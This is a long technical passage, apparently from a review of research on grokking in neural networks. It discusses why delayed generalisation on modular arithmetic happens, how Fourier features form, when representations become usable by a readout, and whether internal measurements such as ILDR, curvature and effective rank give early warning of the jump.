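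All five runs finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. Networks trained on 30–50% of the pairs grokked, while those trained on 60% or more generalised almost immediately. Those trained on 10% or 20% had not generalised after 40,000 steps.

Without weight decay or another suitable form of regularisation, these networks did not grok within the run. Excluded loss didn't rise either, so there was no sign of a Fourier circuit forming. Stronger weight decay made grokking faster. Dropout also produced grokking in some settings, but a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values did not.

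### Why the circuit replaces memorisation

If memorisation already gives perfect training accuracy, why does training build anything else? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the general solution achieves the same training loss with smaller weights. Training with weight decay minimises

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

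where θ stands for all the weights and λ sets the strength of the decay. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the right answer further ahead even when accuracy is perfect, while weight decay pushes the weights down. Suppose memorisation needs weights with a squared length of 900 to give the right answer a lead of 10, and a general circuit needs only 400. Both have the same cross-entropy, but the penalty is 450λ for memorisation and 200λ for the circuit. Gradient descent can therefore lower the total loss by strengthening the circuit and weakening memorisation.

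For the delay to occur, the circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one that gave the right answer on all inputs and one that was right only on the training set. The strength of each table was a product of two trainable numbers, much like the weights a and b in the earlier example. One of these numbers started at 1 for the memorising table and at 0.005 for the general table. The general table's strength began to grow substantially only around step 2,500, and the general table then replaced the other. The delay disappeared when both tables started with the same values, and held-out loss never fell when the general table was the less efficient one.

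The theory also predicts that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small enough subset of the data. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical number of examples, memorisation should therefore need smaller weights than the general circuit. They trained networks on all the pairs for addition modulo 113, then continued with fewer. Below a threshold, held-out accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero, and the threshold hardly changed with the strength of weight decay, as they had predicted.

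They also expected that a network near the threshold might settle on a mixture of the two solutions and only partly generalise. At least 6 of 200 runs ended this way, including one with 83% held-out accuracy. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive evidence for this theory because Varma and colleagues predicted it and it reverses the usual result. But there doesn't seem to be one critical number of examples. Networks that had already grokked reached about 70% held-out accuracy with 800–1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000. The outcome therefore depends on where training starts as well as which solution is more efficient.

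Varma and colleagues also measured the two solutions during an ordinary run. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200. The Fourier part of the right answer's score overtook the rest by step 1,500, but held-out loss only started to fall at step 3,500. This supports the view, in a separate run, that the circuit forms gradually, although their method may credit the Fourier part with some of what the network had memorised. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both parts grew while the total size of the weights fell, so the network was not yet simply replacing one with the other.

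### From lazy to rich training

The efficiency theory leaves two gaps. It doesn't explain why the general circuit is slow to learn, and it relies on weight decay, which the million-step run in the original grokking experiments did not use. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that doesn't require weight decay. (The first author is Tanishq Kumar, not the Akash Kumar who studied alignment in nonlinear networks.)

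In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting values $w_0$ that the network behaves like a linear model:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

In lazy training, the gradients at the initial weights $w_0$ act as fixed features, and the network learns only how much of each to use. In rich training, the features themselves change. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits its training set with unsuitable initial features and only later learns better ones.

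They control laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 100, a change of 0.01 in the raw output changes the final output by 1, so the network can fit its training set while its weights barely move.

Their main example uses the target ½(β·x)², where β is a hidden direction and x has D inputs. The network's initial features mostly capture linear functions, which don't help with this target. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, but one that learns features needs only about D. When the number of examples was between these amounts, the network first fit the training set with a linear function, which raised the held-out loss. Its weights aligned with β after about 1,000–2,000 steps, and the held-out loss then fell. In one comparison, a network failed to generalise with 50 examples, grokked with 120, and with 500 generalised without a delay.

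None of these runs used weight decay, and the weights grew as the network generalised. The same happened on addition modulo 23, in a network with 100 hidden units trained on 90% of the pairs.

The explanation also makes useful predictions about Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Reducing α to 0.15 eliminated grokking. At α = 0.5, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 also eliminated it, and then raising α to 1.4 brought it back. Weight decay keeps changing the network's features, so Kumar and colleagues argue that it helps by ending lazy training.

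### Where the two explanations agree and differ

Both explanations describe a fast solution that fits the training set and a slower one that generalises, and in both, grokking requires a moderate amount of data. The explanations differ on why the slower solution takes over. Varma and colleagues say it produces the same output with smaller weights, while Kumar and colleagues say that training eventually moves beyond the network's initial features.

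The experiments in which the weights grew show that shrinking weights can't be a general explanation of grokking. They are weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation in the cases it was meant to cover, because they used squared error and no weight decay. A fair test would also compare the size of the weights at equal training loss, because the early solution in these runs fit the training set imperfectly and some of the later growth may reflect a better fit.

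The lazy-to-rich account has its own problem with the transformer. Kumar and colleagues found that the transformer's loss soon departed from that of the linear approximation, even though the network still grokked. They accept that a lazy-to-rich transition is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning. *Two Speeds of Learning* found slow representation learning before grokking, which also challenges the idea of a strictly lazy first phase.

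The two accounts can be partly combined. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses training as a fast phase that reaches the lazy solution, then a slow phase that moves towards the rich one. Weight decay can trigger the transition or speed it up. Still, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal link between the size of the weights and delayed generalisation "remains unclear".

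### Why the features are waves

Neither explanation says why the circuit consists of waves. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives them from the gradient in a two-layer network trained with squared error. Let F hold the hidden activations for every training example, V the readout weights and Y the correct answers. Leaving out a step that subtracts averages, the signal that reaches the hidden layer is

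$$G = (Y - FV)V^{\top}$$

At first V is random, so this signal is noise. As the readout begins to learn, V becomes roughly proportional to F⊤Y, and G becomes roughly proportional to YY⊤F. The matrix YY⊤ has a 1 wherever two examples have the same answer and a 0 elsewhere. This pushes each neuron to respond similarly to sums with the same answer and differently to sums with different answers.

Tian proves that training at this stage increases an "energy" function for each neuron, which measures how strongly the neuron's average response varies from answer to answer. For modular addition with an odd modulus and neurons that square their input, the neuron's weights form a wave with a single frequency at every peak of this function.

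A short calculation shows why mixtures lose out. Suppose a neuron weights the number a by $\sum_k r_k\cos(w_k a)$, with $\sum_k r_k^2 = 1$, and treats b in the same way. Squaring the total produces products of waves. When these are averaged over all pairs with a + b = c, products of two different frequencies cancel, which leaves a response that varies as $\sum_k r_k^2\cos(w_k c)$. The energy is then proportional to

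$$\sum_k r_k^4$$

This is 1 for a single frequency but only ½ for an equal mixture of two.

In the theory, weight decay also keeps the hidden layer learning. If the readout could fit the training set perfectly, the error Y − FV would vanish and the hidden layer would stop learning. Weight decay leaves a small error, and the remaining signal is roughly proportional to the strength of the decay. In Tian's experiments on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked with weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero weight decay. The readout weights changed most at first, and the hidden weights followed. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) likewise argues that weight decay induces feature learning.

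Tian says that memorisation has to come before feature learning, but the equations support the weaker claim that the readout has to learn something first. The useful signal appears as soon as V starts to move, well before the network has fitted its training set. Starting V at exactly zero removed the initial noise and sped up feature learning.

Tian also proves that, for addition modulo M, about M log M of the M² possible pairs are enough to preserve the peaks. With too little data, peaks that correspond to memorisation can also appear. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the pairs, small learning rates led to waves, but a larger one led to a solution that didn't generalise.

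### How each neuron ends up with one frequency

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tracks the frequencies inside individual neurons. A randomly initialised neuron contains a little of every frequency. If the initial weights are small, the frequencies grow independently, at rates that depend on their size and on how well the neuron's input and output waves line up. The frequency with the best combination of initial size and alignment comes to dominate the neuron.

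A small initial advantage can become large because growth accelerates. When the waves are lined up, the output depends on three small factors, and a simplified growth equation is dv/dt = v². If one frequency starts at 0.012 and another at 0.010, their sizes at time 82 are about 0.75 and 0.056. The first frequency started 20% larger and is now more than 13 times as large. A circuit can therefore develop continuously and still seem to appear quickly.

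A single neuron gives a noisy answer, but the noise cancels when the network adds the outputs of many neurons with different frequencies and phases. He et al. prove that even an ideal set of neurons leaves two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half as high above the background as the right answer. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 5. The network has to scale up its scores until the softmax makes them negligible.

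The proofs use neurons that square their input, but the experiments mostly use ReLU. To test whether this difference mattered, He and colleagues swapped the activation function in a trained ReLU network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values and fell to about chance with cubes, which suggests that the squaring neurons in the proofs capture the essential part of the mechanism.

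They also studied grokking on addition modulo 23, training on 75% of the pairs with weight decay. All the frequencies grew while the network memorised the training pairs, producing a noisy version of the final waves. The dominant frequency in each neuron then kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and held-out loss dropped sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay became the main influence and held-out accuracy slowly approached 100%.

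This network differs from the earlier transformer in three ways. The solution it would later use was already growing during memorisation, and its weights were still getting larger when held-out loss first fell. Held-out accuracy was not near zero beforehand, because the network could answer any pair it had seen in the opposite order. Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup may therefore overlap more in some networks than in others.

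Grokking on modular arithmetic doesn't require a neural network trained by backpropagation, either. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) produced it with models that learn features through the average gradient outer product, the matrix used earlier to measure which input directions a network responds to. So Tian's signal from the readout to the hidden layer can't be the only cause of delayed generalisation, though it may explain how waves form in two-layer networks.

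## Representations that are ready before the output layer uses them

In Nanda and colleagues' grokking experiment, the Fourier circuit was already strong while memorised answers still outweighed it on held-out examples. To find this, they had to work out the whole circuit first. A simpler method applies to any network that ends in a linear readout. It divides the network into an encoder φ, which is everything up to the final representation, and the readout matrix W:

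$$f(x) = W\varphi(x)$$

The network can give a wrong answer because the representation φ(x) lacks the necessary information or because the output layer W uses that information badly. W can have this problem during grokking, since training adjusts it based only on its results on the training examples.

### Good features and wrong answers

Suppose the correct answer y is −1 or +1, and the representation consists of two numbers. The first is s × y, where s is the strength of a feature that follows the true rule. The second is an accidental feature m, which equals y on every training example but is −1 or +1 at random on new ones.

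Suppose also that W formed when s was 0.2, and gives the two numbers weights of 0.2 and 1. On a new example where m is misleading, the score is (0.2s − 1)y, which has the wrong sign until s passes 5. A new readout fitted to the same training examples, with a penalty on large weights, has weights proportional to s and 1. Its score is therefore proportional to (s² − 1)y and has the right sign once s passes 1. A probe trained on a wider sample, where m is often misleading, can learn to ignore m and succeed at any s above 0.

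At s = 2, the network is therefore right on half of new examples, while the refit is right on all of them. Further training pushes W towards the refit's weights, but only weakly once the network has fitted its training set. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives a similar delay in a simple model. Even when the weight on the useful feature is close to its final value, leftover contributions from irrelevant features can keep test accuracy low.

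In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) found real networks with good features but a bad readout. They trained transformers on addition modulo 113 with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of each update across directions. After grokking, some networks lost most of their accuracy in a single update. In five of these failures, the readout from before the update still had 91–100% held-out accuracy on the new features, while the updated readout had 1–66%. The features had a very large average vector, so a small change in the readout weights added the same large offset to the scores for every input. This offset alone nearly reproduced each failure. Refitting the readout on the training examples brought accuracy back to 98.2–100%.

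These failures happened after grokking, though. At checkpoints where the networks had only memorised their training sets, the same refitting procedure reached at most 1.12%, so the features were evidently not ready at those points of the plateau, at least for this kind of refit.

### Two speeds of learning

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues tracked the encoder and the readout separately on three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition of permutations of five objects, and sparse parity with 40 signs, three of which determine the answer. They trained a fully connected network and a transformer on each task, with three random seeds.

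Their main measure of the encoder is the critical dimension. To measure it, they group the representations by correct answer and project them onto random subspaces. It is roughly the smallest number of dimensions at which a linear boundary can still separate the groups at least half the time. A low value means many different readouts would work, whereas an ordinary probe only tests whether one good readout exists.

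For example, take two clouds of points centred at −2 and +2 on one axis, each with a standard deviation of 1 along that axis. The best readout classifies 97.7% of points correctly, however wide the clouds are in the other direction. A readout tilted by 45° does just as well when the standard deviation in that other direction is 0.1, but its accuracy falls to 58% when the standard deviation is 10.

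The team also used three other kinds of measurement:

- The size and shape of each group, and how the groups line up with each other.
- The accuracy of a linear probe trained on the same examples as the network.
- Kernel alignment, which is high when inputs with the same answer have more similar representations than inputs with different answers. A new readout would then start learning quickly.

On every task and architecture, roughly 20–80% of the total fall in critical dimension on training inputs, and 5–50% on held-out inputs, came before held-out accuracy began to rise. *Two Speeds of Learning* concludes that representation learning is slow but starts early. This counts against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which the features barely change until grokking begins.

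The held-out figures matter more for generalisation, and the lowest of them is small. Both ranges include the period before the network fitted its training set, so some of the fall came before the plateau. Only one of the three parity transformers clearly grokked.

The evidence about the readout is less direct. Kernel alignment was higher on training inputs than on held-out ones, especially after the network had fitted the training set but before held-out performance began to rise. The difference was much smaller in runs without grokking. The paper interprets this as a readout whose updates favour the training examples. But kernel alignment depends only on φ(x) and the labels, not on W, so the result shows a bias in the features, with the encoder organising the training examples better than new ones. Comparing the network's accuracy with a probe's is a more direct test of W.

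### When the plateau hides no progress

The team used that comparison to re-examine the grokking that Liu and colleagues had reported on MNIST's handwritten digits. The setup uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images and unusually large initial weights, six times their normal size in the new runs. Test accuracy ended at only about 80%.

During the plateau, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. *Two Speeds of Learning* concludes that the apparent grokking was an artefact of the training set-up.

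The falling probe accuracy is the stronger evidence, because it contradicts the idea that useful features were steadily building up. The disappearance of the delay under normal settings is weaker evidence, because the team also removed the delay on the algorithmic tasks by changing the training settings, and they regard grokking on those tasks as genuine.

### An encoder that only looked ready

Gomezjurado (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, studied transformers with a separate encoder and a six-layer decoder instead of a single readout. The task was to apply one step of the Collatz rule, which halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. The network read and wrote numbers in base 8. After 2,000 steps, a linear probe on the encoder could tell odd inputs from even ones with 99.7% accuracy, but the network got only about 38% of its outputs right. An early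 version of the paper concluded that the encoder was ready and the decoder caused the delay.

The revised version undermines this evidence, because a probe on an untrained encoder did just as well. The last digit of a base-8 number shows whether the number is odd or even. Gomezjurado also froze the encoder at several checkpoints and trained a new decoder on each for 1,000 steps. Accuracy was 30% with the encoder from step 2,000, 60% from step 50,000 and 93.5% from step 500,000. The original network had generalised at around step 44,000, so in this run the encoder kept improving long afterwards.

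Interventions can help show which part of a network causes a delay. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), applying weight decay only to the decoder made a transformer generalise much sooner, which suggests that an overly flexible decoder contributes to the delay. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) proposes a test of the encoder's role. If the delay occurs because the right structure has not yet formed in the network's representations, supplying that structure should remove the delay, while supplying equally strong but wrong structure should not.

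### Rapid improvement at a nearly constant loss

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Akash Kumar and Karthik Sankaranarayanan measured how far ahead of the network a refit can be. They trained networks on modular addition, looked for a stretch where training loss was almost flat but well above zero, and measured the features in two ways.

One measure is a refit of the readout, fitted to the training pairs alone. The other is the Fourier fraction, the share of the hidden units' variation that depends only on the sum a + b. Let H be a table of hidden activations with one row for each of the p² pairs and one column for each unit. Then

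$$A_H = \frac{\lVert P H\rVert^2}{\lVert C H\rVert^2}$$

where C subtracts each unit's average over all pairs. P does the same after replacing each activation with the unit's average over all pairs that have the same sum. The fraction is 1 if every unit responds only to the sum.

A useful unit can score well below 1. For instance, squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives

$$1 + \cos(w(a+b)) + \cos(w(a-b)) + \tfrac12\cos(2wa) + \tfrac12\cos(2wb)$$

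The variances of the four waves are in the ratio 1 : 1 : ¼ : ¼. Only the first depends on a + b alone, so the Fourier fraction is 1/2.5 = 0.4.

The optimiser is also unusual, because its steps have a fixed length before weight decay. For the hidden weights, the negative gradient is decomposed as $U\Sigma Z^\top$, where Σ contains the sizes of the gradient's separate directions. The update discards these sizes:

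$$W_{\text{hidden}} \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,W_{\text{hidden}} + \eta\,\frac{UZ^\top}{\sqrt r}$$

η is the step size, λ is the weight decay, and r is the number of directions. The readout also takes steps of fixed length, but along its ordinary gradient. Because the step length is fixed, the weights can keep moving even when the gradient is tiny. Weight decay limits the size of the readout, which helps stop the network from lowering its loss indefinitely by becoming more confident.

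The main experiment was 20 runs at p = 31, each training a network with one hidden layer of 512 units on 80% of the pairs. Before starting these runs, the researchers searched on other runs and set the window to updates 4,500 through 12,000.

In every run, the network answered all the training pairs correctly throughout the window, and the training loss varied by only 6.3–7.8%. The loss was about 1.5, compared with 3.43 for uniform guessing, so the network gave the correct answer a probability of roughly 22%. Over the same window, held-out accuracy rose from zero to 91.7–98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

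By update 6,000, the refit had passed 70% held-out accuracy, while the network was still at 5.7% or below. In every run, the refit was first recorded at 90% at update 6,500, while the network reached 90% between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

The Fourier fraction rose mainly because other variation shrank. The part that depends on the sum grew by 22–31%, while the total fell to about a fifth of its initial value. The refit may therefore have improved partly because there was less misleading variation, much as it would in the earlier example if m became weaker.

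The loss also fell slightly, by 1.5–3.4%, while the network's own accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. The researchers then ran a preregistered test at p = 23 that required accuracy to reach 90% with almost no fall in loss. Ten of 20 runs passed, short of the required 18. A second preregistered test required accuracy to reach only 50%, and all 20 new runs passed.

### Two theorems with constructed starting points

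*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* also proves that a network can start to generalise while its training loss is nearly flat. Both theorems cover networks that have one hidden layer and start from weights designed for the proof.

The first theorem applies to primes p of at least 101. The training set contains every pair for which b − a is a nonzero square modulo p, just under half of all pairs. The network keeps classifying every training pair correctly, and the loss stays within 0.0201 of ln p, while held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100% and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. The network starts with "core" units that favour the right answers and "query" units that are active only on held-out pairs and favour wrong answers. Weight decay shrinks the query units until the core units determine the answers on held-out pairs.

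The second theorem uses a random training set that includes each pair with probability 4/5. For sufficiently large primes p, with probability at least 1 − 2/√p, the loss stays within about 5% of a chosen positive level, the refit becomes accurate after one update, and the network becomes accurate only at the end of the window. The chosen loss level can be arbitrarily close to zero. The initial hidden units can already express every function of a and b, so the refit improves by selecting a better predictor, not because the units can express anything new.

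The networks in these proofs are very large. At p = 101, the first theorem needs at least 515,302 hidden units, and the second theorem's formula gives about 102 million. Neither theorem shows that training from random weights would reach the required starting points. The researchers also trained a 512-unit network from random weights on the first theorem's training set. After 40,000 updates, the refit was perfect on held-out pairs, but the network itself got only 25–47% of them right and still missed a few training pairs.

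### Settings where the effect failed

The researchers then set a stricter test for other networks. A nearly flat stretch around the peak of the training loss had to contain at least 75% of the rise in held-out accuracy from 10% to 90%. Within that stretch, the Fourier fraction had to rise by at least 0.02, and the network had to get every training pair right at each check. Final held-out accuracy had to be at least 99%.

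| Hidden layers | Setting | Runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 and 5 | p = 31, width 256 | 34, 40, 39 and 38 of 40 |
| 4 | p = 23 | 0 of 20 |
| 4 | Width 512 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 | Fixed-length steps along the ordinary gradient | 0 of 20 |
| 1 | p = 23 and 31 | 9 and 4 of 10 |
| 1 | p = 47, 61 and 101 | 0 of 10 each |

The networks that used the ordinary gradient direction still generalised, but their training loss kept falling as they did. This comparison slightly favours the special optimiser, because the researchers had tuned the other settings for it. With new settings at p = 47 and 61, only 9 of 160 runs passed the strict test, though 155 passed a looser one that allowed the loss to rise. The experiments show that a network can improve rapidly while its training loss is nearly flat, but they don't suggest that this is typical of grokking.

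For transformers, the researchers also had to multiply the output scores by a trainable number that slowly shrank from 2 towards 1, which made the network less confident. In the main setting, with one block and p = 113, training loss then rose by a median of 33% as held-out accuracy climbed, and all 10 runs passed a separate test designed for transformers. Without the shrinking multiplier, the loss fell by 7–10% and no runs passed. None of the 25 runs with two blocks passed either.

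### The refit can also come second

In the network with one hidden layer, the refit became accurate thousands of updates before the network did. In transformers, the same kind of refit reached 50% held-out accuracy after the network did in all 30 runs, which covered one-block transformers at p = 89 and 113 and two-block transformers at p = 113. The median delay in the main setting was about 1,200 updates.

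They then restricted the refit to the eight strongest frequencies in the representations of the training pairs. In the main setting, this version reached 50% before the network did in all 10 runs, by a median of about 700 updates.

The plain refit was late because it gives equal weight to all 56 frequencies of the answer. When the network reached 50%, its representation contained only 7 to 13 of them. For the other frequencies, the refit relied on memorised details of the training pairs, which caused errors on new pairs. The networks with one hidden layer used every frequency, so the plain refit suited them. At p = 31, restricting the refit to eight frequencies shortened its lead from about 2,800 updates to 2,400 in the one run the researchers checked.

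The next table gives the median number of updates by which each readout led the network, across one-block transformers. A negative number means the readout was later than the network. This comparison uses only held-out pairs whose reversed versions were also held out, so that the network could not answer by swapping the two numbers.

| Readout | p = 113, at 50% | p = 113, at 90% | p = 61, at 50% | p = 61, at 90% |
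|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refit | −1,310 | −2,150 | −680 | −720 |
| Refit, 8 frequencies | +860 | +900 | +800 | −1,160 |
| Refit, 16 frequencies | +500 | +470 | +730 | +610 |
| Logistic regression probe | +30 | +40 | +20 | +80 |
| Network's own scores, 8 frequencies | +810 | +740 | +760 | −1,700 |

The same representations can seem ready before, when or after the network itself becomes accurate, depending on the readout. At p = 61, the result for eight frequencies also depends on the accuracy threshold. By the time these networks reached 90% accuracy, they were using 11 to 19 frequencies, so eight were too few.

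The last row also changes the explanation for the delay. It keeps the network's existing W and only removes the other frequencies from the scores. At p = 113, this gives almost the same lead as the eight-frequency refit. W was therefore already passing on the useful signal, but memorised terms in the scores outweighed it. The refit's lead does not show that the readout was failing to use good features.

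As with other probes, a refit that succeeds only late in training is only weak evidence that the features formed late. To determine when a feature formed, researchers should therefore choose several readouts before looking at held-out results, and report all of them. Like excluded loss, the eight-frequency refit requires knowing that the solution consists of waves.

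## Whether internal measurements give advance warning of the jump

A measure that requires knowing the solution, such as the eight-frequency refit, can show afterwards that a network was making progress. Predicting a jump is harder, and most of the signals researchers have proposed for grokking have some shortcoming.

### What counts as a warning

To give useful warning, an internal measurement must change before held-out performance does, rarely signal a jump in networks that never improve, and work on new tasks. Researchers must also be able to compute it without knowing the solution.

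A measurement can change before every jump and still give no useful warning. Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, trained 180 transformers on modular multiplication and on combining the elements of six groups. In all 179 runs that grokked, the network memorised its training set first. But memorisation would not be a useful warning of grokking, because networks that never generalise also memorise.

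In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) turns these conditions into a scoring rule. An alarm can go off at most once per run, and its lead is the number of steps from the alarm to the jump. Among runs without a jump, the false-alarm rate is the share in which the alarm goes off. Researchers choose the alarm threshold on one set of runs so that this rate is at most 5%, then apply it unchanged to new runs.

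Showing that an alarm has a low false-alarm rate requires many runs without a jump. If the alarm doesn't go off in any of n such runs, its false-alarm rate could be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence, which is 45% for five runs and 26% for ten. Supporting a rate below 5% requires 59 such runs with no alarm.

### Measures that depend on the finished network

Restricted loss fails the first condition because researchers can compute it only after the jump. It uses the finished network's key frequencies, which differ from run to run.

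Restricted loss can also seem to lead held-out accuracy by more than it does. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) computed restricted loss for 29 transformers that grokked addition modulo 97. On average, it had completed half its drop about 2,000 steps before held-out accuracy reached 95%. But 3,000 steps before reaching 95%, held-out accuracy already averaged 16%, compared with about 1% for guessing, so an ordinary accuracy plot would also have given a warning.

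Sivasankar measured roughly the share of hidden units that respond most strongly to the same frequency. Such a measure can depend heavily on knowing the form of the solution. In multiplication, wave patterns with a clear frequency appear only if the answers are listed in a particular order. Modulo 5, for example, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3, and multiplying two numbers adds their positions in this list, counting from zero.

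Sivasankar applied the measure to the same activations with the answers in this order and in ordinary numerical order. For multiplication modulo 59, the measure rose above its threshold and stayed there before grokking in 19 of 20 networks with this order, but in only one with numerical order. Even with the right order, the signal's timing was only weakly related to the timing of grokking, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.18. Sivasankar has withdrawn an earlier claim that this signal causes and predicts grokking.

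### Separation between answers: ILDR

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a measure that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. The name stands for inter/intra-class distance ratio. Let φ(x) be the final representation of a held-out input, $S_c$ the set of inputs with answer c, $\mu_c$ their average representation, and K the number of answers. Then

$$\mathrm{Inter} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{c<c'}\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Intra} = \frac1K\sum_c\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x\in S_c}\lVert\varphi(x)-\mu_c\rVert^2$$

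and ILDR is Inter divided by Intra, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. Suppose one answer has representations at 0 and 6 on a line, and another has them at 2 and 8. The averages are 3 and 5, so the ratio is 4/9 ≈ 0.44. If the points move to 0 and 2 for the first answer and 4 and 6 for the second, the ratio rises to 16/1 = 16.

The alarm goes off when ILDR exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one run and kept it fixed. The main results were:

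| Task | Runs | Step of alarm | Step at 95% held-out accuracy | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication modulo 97 | 8 | 3,500–4,800 | 4,200–5,900 | 500–1,300 (mean 950) |
| Addition modulo 97 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 400 |
| Division modulo 97 | 1 | 6,200 | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Permutations of five objects | 1 | 5,400 | 20,200 | 14,800 |

The lead times are consistent on multiplication, but they are measured to the point where accuracy reaches 95%, which is near the end of the jump. In another test with five networks, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 35%, 32%, 37%, 7% and 99%, so most of the jumps were well under way by then. Golwala doesn't report comparing ILDR with an alarm that goes off when held-out accuracy rises above chance. This is the obvious comparison, because both alarms need the same labelled held-out examples.

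Golwala compared ILDR with the total size of the weights, which crossed its threshold an average of 450 steps after the jump on multiplication but 12,600 steps before it on permutations. A third signal, a running average of the gradient, was early in some runs and thousands of steps late in others. None of the comparisons included networks that never grok under ordinary training, so ILDR's false-alarm rate is unknown.

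With more training data, the alarm no longer came before the jump. It came 500 steps late when the network trained on 40% of the pairs, and exactly at the jump with 50%. Golwala attributes this to representations and accuracy improving together when data are plentiful. But the rule cannot raise an alarm until after step 3,000, and those two networks reached 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100, so these runs provide almost no evidence about when the representations changed.

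Golwala also cut weight decay to a tenth of its value when the alarm went off, which delayed the jump from about step 5,600 to 16,300 on average. This is weak evidence that ILDR tracks a cause of grokking, because Golwala didn't compare it with the same cut made at a different time.

### A signal from the training batches alone

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses no held-out examples at all. Take two training batches, A and B, and let $\theta_{AB}$ be the weights after a step on A and then a step on B. The commutator defect is

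$$D = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

where η is the step size and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the two gradients at the starting weights. If moving the weights doesn't change the gradients, the order of the steps makes no difference and D is zero. A large D means that the loss surface is strongly curved.

Xu's alarm goes off when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its early value. Xu tested it on two tasks. When networks learned to translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the alarm went off 800 to 112,000 steps before held-out accuracy reached 98%, but it missed one of the 12 networks that grokked. When they learned to track how deeply parentheses are nested, it went off 200 to 65,000 steps before that accuracy was reached.

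These leads are long, but some of the alarms were little help in predicting when the jump would come. In three runs on parentheses that differed only in their random seed, the alarm always went off at step 200, while the jumps came at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. Xu also finds that the lead grows slightly faster than in proportion to the time of the jump, with exponents of 1.18 and 1.13. An alarm that always went off at a fixed step c would show the same pattern. If the jump comes at step t, the lead is t − c, and its slope on logarithmic axes is t/(t − c), which is above 1.

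False alarms are a concern here too. Xu reports that networks that did not grok modular arithmetic still showed a 30- to 50-fold rise in curvature, well above the tenfold part of the rule, though D might not have reached 20.

### Rank falls after accuracy has risen

Another candidate is the rank of the weight matrices, which a researcher can compute without any examples. *Grokking, Rank Minimization and Generalization in Deep Learning* reported that generalisation coincides with the discovery of low-rank weights. Mehendale and Chopra tested the timing more closely with the effective rank,

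$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i s_i\ln s_i\Bigr), \qquad s_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

where the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how strongly the matrix acts along its separate directions. A matrix that acts equally along k directions has an effective rank of k. If two directions have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the effective rank is 1.38.

All 29 transformers memorised their training pairs within 250 steps but took 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95% held-out accuracy. The effective rank of the weights entering the MLP fell in two stages. During the first 4,000 steps, weight decay erased the random initial weights, which lowered the rank to about 60% of its starting value. This happened whether or not the network later grokked, so the early fall can't be used to predict the jump.

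The second fall in rank was steepest about 900 steps after accuracy reached 95%, regardless of when that happened. The fall began about 1,900 steps before accuracy reached 95%, but by then held-out accuracy had already reached 10% in 28 of the 29 networks. Rank is therefore better for confirming a jump than for predicting one. After step 4,000, rank fell by about 60% in networks that grokked and by 15–23% in seven that did not.

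Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, also finds a delay in small MLPs, where the embedding's effective rank kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after generalisation. The delay depends on the architecture. In a transformer, 87% of the fall in rank was complete at the jump without layer normalisation, compared with 25% with it.

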